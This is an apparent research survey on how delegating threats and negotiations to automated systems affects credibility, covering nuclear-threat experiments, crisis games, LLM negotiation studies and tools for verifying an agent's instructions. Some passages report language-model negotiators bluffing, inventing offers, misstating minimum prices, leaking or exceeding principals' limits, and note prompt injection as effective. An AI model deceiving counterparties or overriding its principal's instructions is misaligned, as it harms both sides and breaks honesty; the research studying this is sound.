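The 2024 public study again found that automation made the threat more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article about the results, reports a difference of over 13 points in a sample of over 1,000, figures that fit this study. The difference in willingness to back down was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

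The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, but they did not find the threat significantly more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the MPs' average answers, including those about a vaguer warning in which Putin told NATO not to attack his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons.

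| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use if NATO does not cross it | not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Making the nuclear threat explicit affected the MPs more than automating it did. The nine-point effect is modest evidence about political leaders, since nine per cent of 117 MPs is about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence across the three studies somewhat inconsistent.

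### Why back down from a threat that is no more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers but tested neither. An MP who backed down might find it easier to justify the decision to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated system. Or MPs might have been less confident in their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology was new and nobody can reason with a computer as they might with a leader, so with nuclear war at stake they may have preferred the safer course.

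If the explanation based on uncertainty is right, the automated threat worked on the MPs partly because it was *harder* to read. People who care only about average outcomes would treat two threats alike if they put the chance of an attack at 39 per cent for both, so on this explanation the MPs must also have disliked not knowing how far to trust that figure.

In the 2023 study, automation increased the public's estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear use by more than 13 points, while the MPs' estimates hardly changed. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. They also argue that fear of an accident could help Russia by making its opponents more willing to back down.

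That argument works only if backing down would reduce the danger. Schelling's black box stops once the other side complies, but these respondents were estimating the risk of an accident when NATO had not crossed the line. Automation raised the public's estimate of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO defied Russia and by about 13 points if it complied. Among MPs, the gap between the risks of defiance and compliance was about 12 points when Putin controlled the weapons and 11 when a computer did. The questions may not be fully comparable, but at face value automation made Russia seem more dangerous to the public without making defiance any riskier relative to compliance.

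### What the respondents knew about the system

In every study, respondents had much better information than a real government could expect. Those given the automated version read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the launch system "has been turned on." In the 2023 study, they also read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision.

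The experiment therefore assumes the observability that is in dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz gave respondents the announcement and proof that it was true, and in 2023 they also nearly ruled out an override. Respondents still had to judge whether the machine would work as described.

Schwartz and Horowitz gave similar confirmation of Putin's order in the human-controlled version, which made the comparison fair. But their results show only how people respond to automation they have good reason to believe in. The researchers acknowledge that doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat, and they leave the precise role of that doubt to future research.

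Such doubt can last for decades. The Soviet Perimeter system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear attack, but accounts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). People also disagree about whether Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, exists, although Putin spoke in 2018 of developing it.

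In their article on the results, Schwartz and Horowitz explain why a government would struggle to prove that it had automated its weapons. It would not want to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Other governments would have reason to doubt the claim, because they know that leaders dislike giving up control over such decisions. And if automated threats bring an advantage, a government has a reason to claim that it has a system when it doesn't. The incentive to bluff, which makes human threats hard to believe, therefore also makes it hard to believe a government that says a machine will carry out its threat.

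Governments can make their claims about AI more believable by sending costly signals. A 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds. The two familiar kinds are tying hands, here through public commitments on AI, and sinking costs, for example in facilities to test it. The brief adds "installment costs", which a government incurs over time, for instance by continuing to verify its AI systems, and "reducible costs", which it incurs at the start but may later recover, for instance by investing in AI models that are easier to interpret.

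Most of CSET's examples would show that a government is being careful with AI, not that it is ready to fight. But a system that outsiders could interpret would also make a threat more believable, because they could see what would trigger it. CSET warns that being transparent enough to send a signal can conflict with security, the same difficulty Schwartz and Horowitz raise about source code.

Schwartz and Horowitz say their results suggest that an opponent might consider backing down if there is a reasonable chance that the system exists. This is plausible, but they did not vary that chance. If people weighted the effect of a claim by how likely they thought it was to be true, a claim they thought 50 per cent likely would raise the estimated risk of nuclear use by about 6 points instead of 12, and one they thought 10 per cent likely would raise it by about 1.

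The effect of such a shift depends on how close the counterparty already was to giving way. In the base game with 30 per cent of farms resolved, the restaurants stop making the hard demand once they think there is an 11 per cent chance that an unresolved farmer's software would permanently refuse it. A farmer could therefore bluff successfully about having such software, but only while enough farmers really had it to keep the restaurants' estimate above that level.

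### Crisis games with an unknown AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, held two crisis games in early 2023 to study what happens when people don't know how a rival uses AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games, which had 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

The players advised Green, a fictional country in a crisis with its rival Purple over Green's ally Orange. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups in separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but only one learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. Purple's moves followed a script that became more aggressive each round, though the players didn't know this.

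In the opening round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were overall. Both groups discussed ways to calm the crisis and wanted to gather more intelligence.

CSIS reports that the uninformed players sought more diplomatic contact to reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI. This finding is based on the players' discussions, and their choices from the menu do not clearly support it. The informed group chose the mildest options, which were mostly diplomatic or intelligence activities, ten times, and the uninformed group chose them four times. Options in the middle of the scale made up 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices and 36 per cent of the informed group's. CSIS interprets these mid-scale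 choices as attempts to probe Purple's abilities and resolve.

In the next round, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. The players then had to choose a military response and which part of Purple's forces to target. The uninformed players leaned towards hitting weapons because they knew too little about Purple's decision-making to attack it. The informed players talked about disrupting Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis down. This difference was not statistically significant either.

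The groups diverged in the third round, after Purple attacked Green directly and damaged some of its early-warning radars. Informed players chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Uninformed players chose a significantly more aggressive response, though still without nuclear weapons. They argued that escalating was the best way to keep hostilities from growing, and they meant the stronger response to make up for what they didn't know about Purple's AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought it was that their choices would lead to nuclear escalation.

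### What 29 players can show

If the 29 players split about evenly, each group had 14 or 15. With groups that small, a standard test would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 30 per cent of one group choosing an option compared with 80 per cent of the other. The lack of a significant difference in the opening round is therefore weak evidence that the groups behaved alike.

The one significant result is also uncertain. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold would still be about one in four. The players in each room also talked to one another, so one persuasive person could have influenced several choices. CSIS calls for more participants, more non-American players and games with several levels of AI.

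The informed players may also have reacted to what the information said, not only to having it. CSIS describes the AI capabilities in their version as "known and balanced", so they knew that Purple had no great advantage. A group told that Purple was far ahead might have been no calmer than the uninformed players.

The uncertainty in the games also differs from the kind that a negotiator's hidden instructions create. The players didn't know what Purple's AI could do, but they assumed that human leaders were using it and would make the important decisions. Nobody had told a machine what to accept or when to attack. In the farm example, the restaurants would be negotiating with the farmer herself, without knowing how much software she uses to study the market. They might worry that she knows something they don't, but they wouldn't have to guess a delegate's orders.

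### A visible threat and an unknown system

In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, some respondents became more willing to back down when they faced an automated threat that intelligence agencies had confirmed. In the CSIS experiment, however, players attacked more forcefully once the fighting had spread if they didn't know how their rival used AI. The scenarios differ too much to compare directly, but a government that automated its threats to make rivals back down could not count on that response if those rivals were unsure what it had built.

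To find out whether an opaque delegate makes resolve harder to read, researchers would need to compare three groups. The first would face a human negotiator, the second an automated one whose orders they had seen and could trust, and the third an automated one whose orders were hidden. Schwartz and Horowitz's comparison resembles that between the first and second groups. CSIS's loosely resembles that between the second and third, but it varied what players knew about the systems' capability rather than their orders. Neither study compares a human with an automated system whose orders are hidden.

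The other two results do not determine the missing one. Suppose people think a confirmed automated threat is 12 points more likely to be carried out than a human one. If hiding the machine's orders lowered that estimate by 5 points, they would still find its threat more believable than the human's, but a drop of 20 points would make it less believable. Belief in the threat is also only part of the question, since people might be sure that a machine would attack and still know little about how much its owner was willing to lose.

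Real crises do not yet provide enough evidence to show how people read threats backed by automated systems. Horowitz thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how advances in AI will affect nuclear stability, because states have barely begun to build AI into their nuclear systems. Commercial bargaining is easier to study because researchers can hide a delegate's instructions from one group, show them to another, and compare the resulting deals without putting anyone in danger.

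## From 2025: Language models as negotiators and what they leave hidden

Since 2025, researchers have run well over 100,000 negotiations between language models, and some firms already bargain this way. Walmart, for example, uses software from Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). Most of the experiments put models on both sides, so they show more about what a model reveals than about whether a person in its place would have revealed more.

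### What the restaurants cannot see

Suppose the farmer has a language model negotiate for her by text. The restaurants don't know which model it is or how it behaves under pressure. They can't read its system prompt (the standing instructions she has given it), and they don't know her fallback. They also can't tell whether the model follows her instructions, or whether she can overrule it or disown what it does. The restaurants would also lack some of this information if a lawyer negotiated for her.

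| What the restaurants don't know | Would a lawyer hide it too? | What helps them with a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is negotiating | No | They know his name and can ask about his past deals |
| How it behaves under pressure | Partly | They can watch him hesitate or lose his temper |
| Its system prompt | Yes, his instructions are confidential | There may be things he won't say for any client |
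| The farmer's fallback | Yes | He may let something slip |
| Whether it follows her instructions | Partly | A lawyer who ignored his clients would lose them |
| Whether she can overrule or disown it | Partly | He may have to phone her, and he can contradict her later |

Most of these are facts about the delegate, but they affect how well the restaurants can judge the farmer. If her software refuses 20, she may have another buyer. She may also have written a tough prompt or chosen a model that rarely concedes, whoever uses it, or the software may have made a mistake.

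### Which model is it?

Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba negotiate wholesale contracts. A seller that could make a product for 30 a unit bargained with a buyer that could resell it for 60. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and neither earned anything without a deal. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The study covers 9,840 negotiations.

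When each model bargained against a copy of itself, buyers took an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The prompts were the same for every company, so the differences came from the models. When the leading models from the three companies faced one another, Qwen kept 27 per cent of the gains as a seller. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two models moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

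Restaurants that get a low price from a farm's software therefore can't tell whether the farm has a poor fallback or just uses a model that sells badly. A lawyer's temperament can mislead them in the same way. But they know who the lawyer is and can ask others about him, whereas the farmer can switch models overnight without telling anyone.

Delay is also hard to interpret. In bargaining theory, holding out can suggest that a negotiator loses little by waiting. Liang and Xu told the models how much each side's gains would shrink with every round. Talks lasted longer when gains shrank slowly, averaging 3.39 rounds when both sides were patient and 2.63 when the buyer was very impatient. But the choice of model made a bigger difference, with averages ranging from 2.45 rounds for the quickest model to 3.75 for the slowest. Someone who doesn't know which model they face could easily mistake a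 slow model for a patient principal.

### What the system prompt changes

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In about 120,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents whose prompts stressed warmth reached deals more often but took less from them, while dominant agents took more.

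The restaurants may therefore learn from a friendly tone only that the farmer asked for one. Lawyers can act friendly too, but it is harder for them to adopt a new personality for each client.

Liang and Xu argue that the most powerful setting in a prompt is how patient the model should be. A farmer who loses money with every week of delay can tell her software to bargain as though she had all year. The four factors in their calculation together explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in how the two sides split the gains. They report that patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained share, or about 14 per cent of the total variation. The calculation left out which company made the model, although that clearly mattered.

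Both sides also knew both patience settings, and Liang and Xu leave cases where patience is hidden to future work. Their setup is therefore closer to Schelling's visible orders than to Katz's secret orders, which the other side can't react to.

Liang and Xu cite a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote prompts for the same model. The negotiations reproduced and even amplified the differences between those people. A counterparty might therefore still learn something about the principal from how her software bargains.

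The prompt may not stay secret either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompt injection, or manipulating a model through the text it reads, was somewhat useful in their competition.

### Do a model's offers reveal the principal's position?

In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The buyer could pay at most $235,000, the seller could accept no less than $225,000, and each side knew only its own limit. In an earlier study of the same task, people typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Two of the models typically settled at the seller's minimum of $225,000, and the other two typically settled between that and the midpoint.

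When selling, three of the models often revealed their minimum price early, even though they were instructed not to. This removed the ambiguity about how low their principals would go, to the principals' disadvantage. Models also bluffed. One invented an alternative offer 7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people.

Shah and colleagues then changed the prompts to give one side a strong or weak position by varying its alternatives and how urgently it needed a deal. The seller's position had little effect on the median prices, given here in thousands of dollars.

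| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 |

With the first three models, a buyer could learn nothing about the seller's position from the typical price, and with the fourth, the buyer would draw the wrong conclusion. The seller's stubbornness was no more reliable as a sign of its position. GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid in its concessions when its position was strong if the prompt described the house and similar properties nearby, but more rigid when its position was weak if the prompt omitted those details.

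These results come from small models that newer ones have since overtaken. The human data cover only the ordinary version of the task, so the experiment doesn't show that people's offers would have revealed more about a strong or weak position.

The newer models in Liang and Xu's study did respond to their position, though less than theory predicts. The buyer received 40 per cent of the gains when the seller was much more patient and 71 per cent when the buyer was much more patient, compared with predictions of about 13 and 91 per cent. The split therefore moved by 31 points instead of 78. It still shows who was in the stronger position, but differences between models could easily hide this from a counterparty. The Chlaß and Miettinen experiment found that people also pull outcomes towards an even split.

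Models can also reveal limits they have been told to hide. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent below the seller's wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. Buyers with larger budgets accepted offers sooner, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. A seller could therefore guess from a buyer's weak bargaining that its principal had a large budget. Some buyers told the seller their budget when asked. Sellers then raised their offers towards that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

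Liang and Xu's negotiations also revealed private information. Buyers that made the first offer asked for about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Theory predicts this, since a buyer with high demand loses sales if it orders too little.

Models' claims about their limits are less informative. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that informed models misled their opponents without getting better deals. In another version of their experiment, neither side knew the other's limit, as may be the case with the farm and the restaurants. On the honesty scale from 0 to 4, sellers in this version scored between 0.96 and 1.35, and buyers between 1.45 and 1.81. One seller, running on Claude Opus 4.7, named a minimum about $1 above its real one. But models were also more suspicious of each other's claims than when only one side was informed, and a claim changes little if both sides expect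 exaggeration.

How much an offer reveals also depends on who reads it. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), models sold car options to simulated buyers without knowing how much each buyer would pay. They saw the buyer's age group, income group and responses, and had up to five turns. Across 7,500 negotiations they closed more than 99 per cent of deals, but the best model earned an average of $6,749, compared with $6,572 for a seller that acted at random and $14,774 for one that followed a simple rule for making gradual concessions. Lei warns against concluding from one simulator that models are bad at pricing in general. Still, restaurants that rely on their own model may fail to notice what the farmer's software reveals.

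### When the delegate makes mistakes

The base game, with 30 per cent of farms resolved, shows what happens when delegates make mistakes. Suppose an unresolved farmer's software wrongly refuses the hard demand with probability d, and a resolved farmer's software wrongly accepts it with probability e. Either kind of software accepts an even split. The hard demand is then worth

80 × [0.7(1 − d) + 0.3e].

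| d | e | Value of the hard demand | What the restaurants offer | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56 | 20 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.8 | 20 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.2 | 50 | 0% |

In the second row, the hard demand is still better for the restaurants than the 50 they would get from an even split, so they make the hard demand and more talks fail. In the third row, they expect so many refusals that the even split is better, and every negotiation succeeds.

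Yet the farmer's resolve is hardest to read in the third row. Without mistakes, the software refuses 20 only if the farmer is resolved. When d and e are both 0.1, a farmer whose software refuses has a 0.79 probability of being resolved, and raising d to 0.2 lowers this to 0.66. So more ambiguity does not necessarily mean more conflict.

This only works if the restaurants have a good idea of the error rates. Suppose d is 0.2 and e is 0.1, but the restaurants believe that the software follows orders perfectly. They so make the hard demand, and 41 per cent of talks fail.

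Software that accepts low offers too easily causes a different problem. If 40 per cent of farms are resolved and nobody's software makes mistakes, the hard demand is worth only 48, so the restaurants split evenly. If resolved farmers' software wrongly accepts 20 one time in ten, the hard demand is worth 51.2, so the restaurants switch to it and 36 per cent of talks fail. A resolved farmer whose software accepts gets 20, when she could have earned 45 elsewhere.

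Hiding the model can even prevent breakdowns. Suppose again that 30 per cent of farms are resolved, and that half the farms use a model with d = 0 and half use one with d = 0.4, with e at 0.1 for both. Restaurants that can't tell the models apart use the average d of 0.2 and offer every farm 50. If they can tell them apart, they make the hard demand to farms with the more obedient model, and 27 per cent of those talks fail. Transparency about the model therefore helps the restaurants in this example but makes breakdowns more common.

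### How often do they make mistakes?

Zhu and colleagues measured how often AI agents buying on someone's behalf agreed to pay more than the buyer's budget. The rate ranged from 0.36 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an account of the study, gives the example of a buyer with $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone, whose agent bargained the price down to $900 and accepted.

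Liang and Xu told every model to reject deals that would lose money. The weakest group still agreed to a loss for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. Two older models that could not reason through a problem before answering made nearly all of these mistakes. The error e may therefore be close to zero in current models, at least when the limit is a clear number.

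There is less evidence on d. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, where a deal was always possible, the models reached one 98.9 per cent of the time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' models reached a deal at least 97.5 per cent of the time. But the models in both studies could make counter-offers over several rounds, so these figures don't show how often they would refuse a poor final offer. In Zhu and colleagues' study, some of the weaker buyers kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until they ran out of rounds.

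If d and e were both 2 per cent, the value of the hard demand would fall from 56 to 55.4, and the share of talks that fail would rise from 30 to 30.8 per cent. On these figures, ordinary mistakes by good models would hardly affect the base game. None of the studies used human delegates, so they can't show whether a lawyer would make fewer mistakes.

Error rates may also depend on the opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had the small model they trained for profit sell to an untrained copy of itself. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, the seller's messages stayed bland while its prices became unreasonable. That model also closed fewer deals, and in some conditions the two sides' total gains fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available.

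So the farmer's software might follow its instructions in every test she runs and still give in to a negotiator trained to pressure it, which means she may not know her own delegate's e. People give in under pressure too, but a farmer who has worked with a lawyer for years has probably seen how he handles it.

### Can the principal overrule or disown it?

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, offer some evidence on how much control people want to keep. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an "advisor" that suggested moves they could change, one with a "coach" that commented on their plans, and one with a "delegate" that made moves for them that they could not veto. People could also play any turn themselves. On average they earned most with the delegate, but they preferred the advisor.

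If the farmer has the same preference, the restaurants are right to suspect that she has kept the power to overrule her software. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since its participants could take back control on their next turn. They also chose privately whether to use the AI, and the other players saw only the resulting offer. If the farmer sometimes types the messages herself, the restaurants may not know whether an offer came from her or the software either.

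Besides openly overruling the delegate, the farmer may be able to disown its decision by saying that it was never hers, for instance because the software refused 20 by mistake. She can blame a lawyer in the same way, but he can contradict her and may refuse to work for her again. If she alone holds the system prompt and the records, the restaurants have no easy way to check her story.

If the farmer can blame her software, backing down is less embarrassing, which weakens her threats. In the base game, software that always refuses 20 protects an unresolved farmer as long as the chance that she steps in is below about 89 per cent. If having that excuse raises the chance from 80 to 95 per cent, the restaurants offer 20 instead of 50. The farmer would be better off if everyone knew she had to stand by whatever her software did.

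The farmer can use the same excuse after a deal if her software accepts 50 and another buyer then offers 60. She can claim that the software had no authority to accept the first offer, and genuine mistakes like the $900 iPhone make this more plausible. Whether she could escape the contract depends on its terms and the law, but even an honest farmer's agreement is worth less if the restaurants expect a dispute over it.

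Counterparties could ask the principal to confirm every deal personally. That would make agreements more dependable, but it would also bring her into each negotiation, where they could test whether she would settle for less than her software demanded.

### What people show without meaning to

Human negotiators can give themselves away through their faces, their pauses and their past behaviour. In *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, Jahan and Mell (2025) had 82 people bargain over items such as antique lamps and cuckoo clocks, and invited them to share their facial expressions by webcam. Of the 28 who declined, 11 (39.3 per cent) lied during the negotiation, compared with 9 of the 54 who agreed (16.7 per cent). Those who declined also got better results.

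People chose whether to show their faces, so hiding may not have caused anyone to lie, as those who planned to lie may have preferred to hide. Either way, an opponent who knew that someone had declined to show their face would have had reason to be more suspicious. A farmer who sends software to negotiate with restaurants also hides her face, but she may do it only to save time, so the restaurants learn little from her choice.

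Jahan and Mell told some participants that their opponent was a person and others that it was an AI, though every opponent followed the same script. What participants were told made no significant difference to how often they lied.

If the farmer hesitates over an offer of 20, she may be tempted by it, but if a model is negotiating for her, a long pause may show only that she is using a larger model. In the chip-trading experiment, the researchers used a model that took about 11 seconds on average to respond, and rejected a slightly better model because it took more than 40.

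Using an AI delegate also changes whose reputation suffers from a bluff. If restaurants find out that a lawyer bluffed, they trust him and his client less. A popular model caught bluffing may lose their trust for every farm that uses it, so the farmer who wrote the prompt bears only part of the harm and has less reason to hold back. But restaurants that have bought from her for ten years still know how she behaved in earlier disputes, and may know who else buys her vegetables, even if a model now negotiates for her. Using an AI delegate therefore removes more information when the two sides are strangers or only meet through software.

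### Is a model easier to predict than a person?

There is a good argument that it is. Restaurants that know which model the farm uses can often rent the same one and bargain with it hundreds of times, which is a cheap version of the inspected copies that Clifton and colleagues imagined. Miceli-Barone and colleagues spent about $1,000 on four commercial models that each took part in 320 negotiations. That is less than a dollar per negotiation, including the cost of having another model judge them.

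A few hundred trials can be enough to learn a lot. Before their main competition round, Vaccaro and colleagues used earlier results to simulate competitions of different sizes, and found that with 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same agent typically won at least 95 per cent of the time. In the delegate-error example, the restaurants' choice depends on whether d is above 0.15 when e is 0.1. The restaurants could estimate a rate near that level to within about 5 percentage points with 200 trials, but only to within about 16 points with 20 trials, which is too wide a margin to tell 0.1 from 0.2.

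Many principals also share the same few models, so the restaurants can apply what they learn from one farm to the next. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, five models from three companies behaved similarly, and with each one the less informed side took between 58 and 70 per cent of the gains. A buyer who knew only that it faced one of these models could have predicted a good deal about how the model would bargain. Human negotiators chosen at random may differ much more, although the study didn't test this.

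Shared models also make mistakes more predictable. If one buyer discovers how to make a popular model accept a bad offer, every farm using that model is at risk, whereas a weakness in one lawyer affects only his own clients.

However, trials with the restaurants' own prompt may not reliably show how the model behaves with the farmer's prompt. The agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition all ran on one model but got consistently different results because people had given them different instructions. The farmer might also use an older version of the model, or one trained further to bargain.

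Suppose the restaurants had her exact model and prompt, except for the line giving her fallback. They could run 200 negotiations with a fallback of 15 and another 200 with a fallback of 45. If the software refused an offer of 20 far more often in the second set, a refusal in the real negotiation would be good evidence that she was resolved. If it refused equally often in both, as a model that ignores its principal's position would, they could predict its behaviour accurately but would still put the chance that she was resolved at 30 per cent. They could run this test only if she showed them the prompt and proved that it was the one in use.

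## From 2025: Ways to prove what a delegate has been told

If the restaurants knew they had the right model and prompt, they could learn a lot by testing the farmer's software themselves. Since 2025, researchers and payment companies have been building tools that could give them part of that assurance.

Suppose the farmer makes four separate claims to the restaurants: her software runs on a particular model, she has ordered it to refuse anything under 50, nobody can change the order or overrule the software, and it will in fact refuse. The model might ignore her order, or it might obey while she stands ready to overrule it by phoning the restaurants herself.

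Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, makes a similar division in a model where buyer and seller both delegate to software. Different evidence covers each of three stages, which are what a principal authorised, which data the software used and whether the approved code produced the offer. Xie multiplies the coverage of each stage to find how much is proven overall. If the restaurants thought the farmer's four claims were independent and each 90 per cent likely to be true, they would put the chance that all four were true at about 66 per cent.

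The restaurants would need much less than that to change their offer. If 30 per cent of farms are resolved, they stop making the hard demand once they think there is an 11 per cent chance that an unresolved farmer's software would refuse it for good. Four independent claims, each 58 per cent likely to be true, would be enough. Fairly weak evidence about a delegate can therefore protect a farmer, although the restaurants learn nothing about her resolve from it.

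| Tool | Which model? | Which instructions? | Can nobody overrule it? | How will it behave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation: a chip signs a record of the software it is running | Only if the model runs on that machine | Yes, if the record covers the prompt | Not proven | Only what fixed code enforces |
| Proof of inference: a mathematical proof that a model produced an answer | Yes | Can show that the prompt stayed the same | Not proven | Not proven |
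| Signed mandate: a principal's signature on spending limits | Not proven | Only the limits | Not proven | Only that it stays within the limits |
| Published prompt | Not proven | Not that it is in use | Not proven | Not proven |
| Outside audit | If the auditor checks | If the auditor checks | Only on the day of the audit | Only in the auditor's tests |

None of these tools proves that the farmer can't step in, because they only check her software. A contract that fines her for dealing with the restaurants directly would be stronger evidence that she will stay out, like the bet in Schelling's house sale.

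### Sealed machines

Some computer chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify AI agents, the seal keeps out even the machine's owner. When the program loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program's code, which would change if anyone altered a line. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer or cloud company vouches for. Someone far away can then check whether the fingerprint matches that of code they have read.

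In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this method to let users verify that an agent's messages had been checked for harmful or false content, while keeping the agent and its system prompt secret. They wrapped the agent in a public program that ran the check. They then tried altering the check's code, the signed record and the agent's replies, and verification caught all 210 attempts. The sealed version took about a third longer to respond, and the server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

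A farmer could use the same design with a check that blocks any acceptance below 50. She could keep her model and fallback secret, and the restaurants would still know that this program won't accept 20. Jin and colleagues did not test a price check, but it should be more reliable than theirs, which caught only 54 per cent of unsafe messages, because ordinary code can compare two numbers without error. The difficulty would be ensuring that the software can close a deal only by entering a number, since a model might otherwise agree to 20 in words the check doesn't recognise.

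The design would not prove which model she was using. The agent in the experiment used GPT-5.1 over the internet. The sealed program could show that it had contacted OpenAI's real service, but users had to trust OpenAI about what ran there. They also had to trust Amazon, which supplied the sealed machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of such evidence depends on the chip's design and the list of approved software that the user checks against. As with the inspected copies in open-source game theory, the farmer might also keep a second, softer delegate on another machine.

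Phones already use sealed areas to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out to businesses. Their use with AI agents is still closer to a demonstration. Jin and colleagues put their agent on the messaging service Telegram, where people chatting with it could ask for the proof.

### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a computation was correct without seeing all of its inputs. A company first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that ties the company to one exact set of weights (the numbers fixed during training). Each answer then comes with a proof that those weights produced it. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the user checks the commitment against the company's announced model.

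Such a proof could also cover a hidden prompt. If the farmer committed to her prompt before the talks, she could show that the same text was used for every message, so the restaurants would know she hadn't softened it halfway through. They also wouldn't have to trust a chip maker. But if she rents her model, only the company that runs it could produce the proofs.

The main obstacle has been the time these proofs take to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion weights, though users could check the proof in under three seconds. A model needs a separate run for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way from a model nearly twice as large would take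 18 days. The 2026 paper also describes a much faster method that gives a weaker guarantee.

That estimate may already be out of date. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews newer systems that prove a whole answer at once. One handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute, but with models of under 300 million weights. A company has claimed 53 tokens a *second* for a model with 31 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 200-word message would take about five seconds. The claim comes from the company's own blog and has not been peer reviewed, so it is too early to say that the speed problem is solved.

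Even an instant proof would not establish how a model will behave. It shows only that the model calculated its answer correctly, and that answer can still be foolish. If the restaurants talk the farmer's software into accepting 20 despite its orders, the proof for that message will still be valid.

### Does a signed mandate give away the buyer's limit?

Payment companies have approached the problem by limiting what an agent can spend. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. Suppose the restaurants now have the AI agent, and it is shopping for vegetables while their owner is away. The owner signs a *mandate* stating what the agent may do, and other parties check it before any money moves. If the mandate showed the farm the most that the restaurants would pay, the farm could charge exactly that.

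AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* mostly does not support this worry, because the protocol splits the instructions in two. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the seller. A separate Payment Mandate contains the price limit and goes to the payment network, the seller's payment processor and the company that supplies the card details. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also requires an agent to show each party only the limits needed for that party's check. Mastercard describes a similar rule for Verifiable Intent, a standard it developed with Google for recording what a buyer authorised.

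There are two gaps. First, a seller may act as its own payment processor, and could then see the limit. This would happen only after it had signed a price, too late to raise that price, but it could use the limit when negotiating next season. Second, a Checkout Mandate can list the sellers that the agent may buy from. The farm sees its own name and a scrambled code for each of the others, so it could count the codes and find out that the restaurants had no other seller to buy from. To guard against this, AP2 lets the app that collects the owner's signature add decoy codes.

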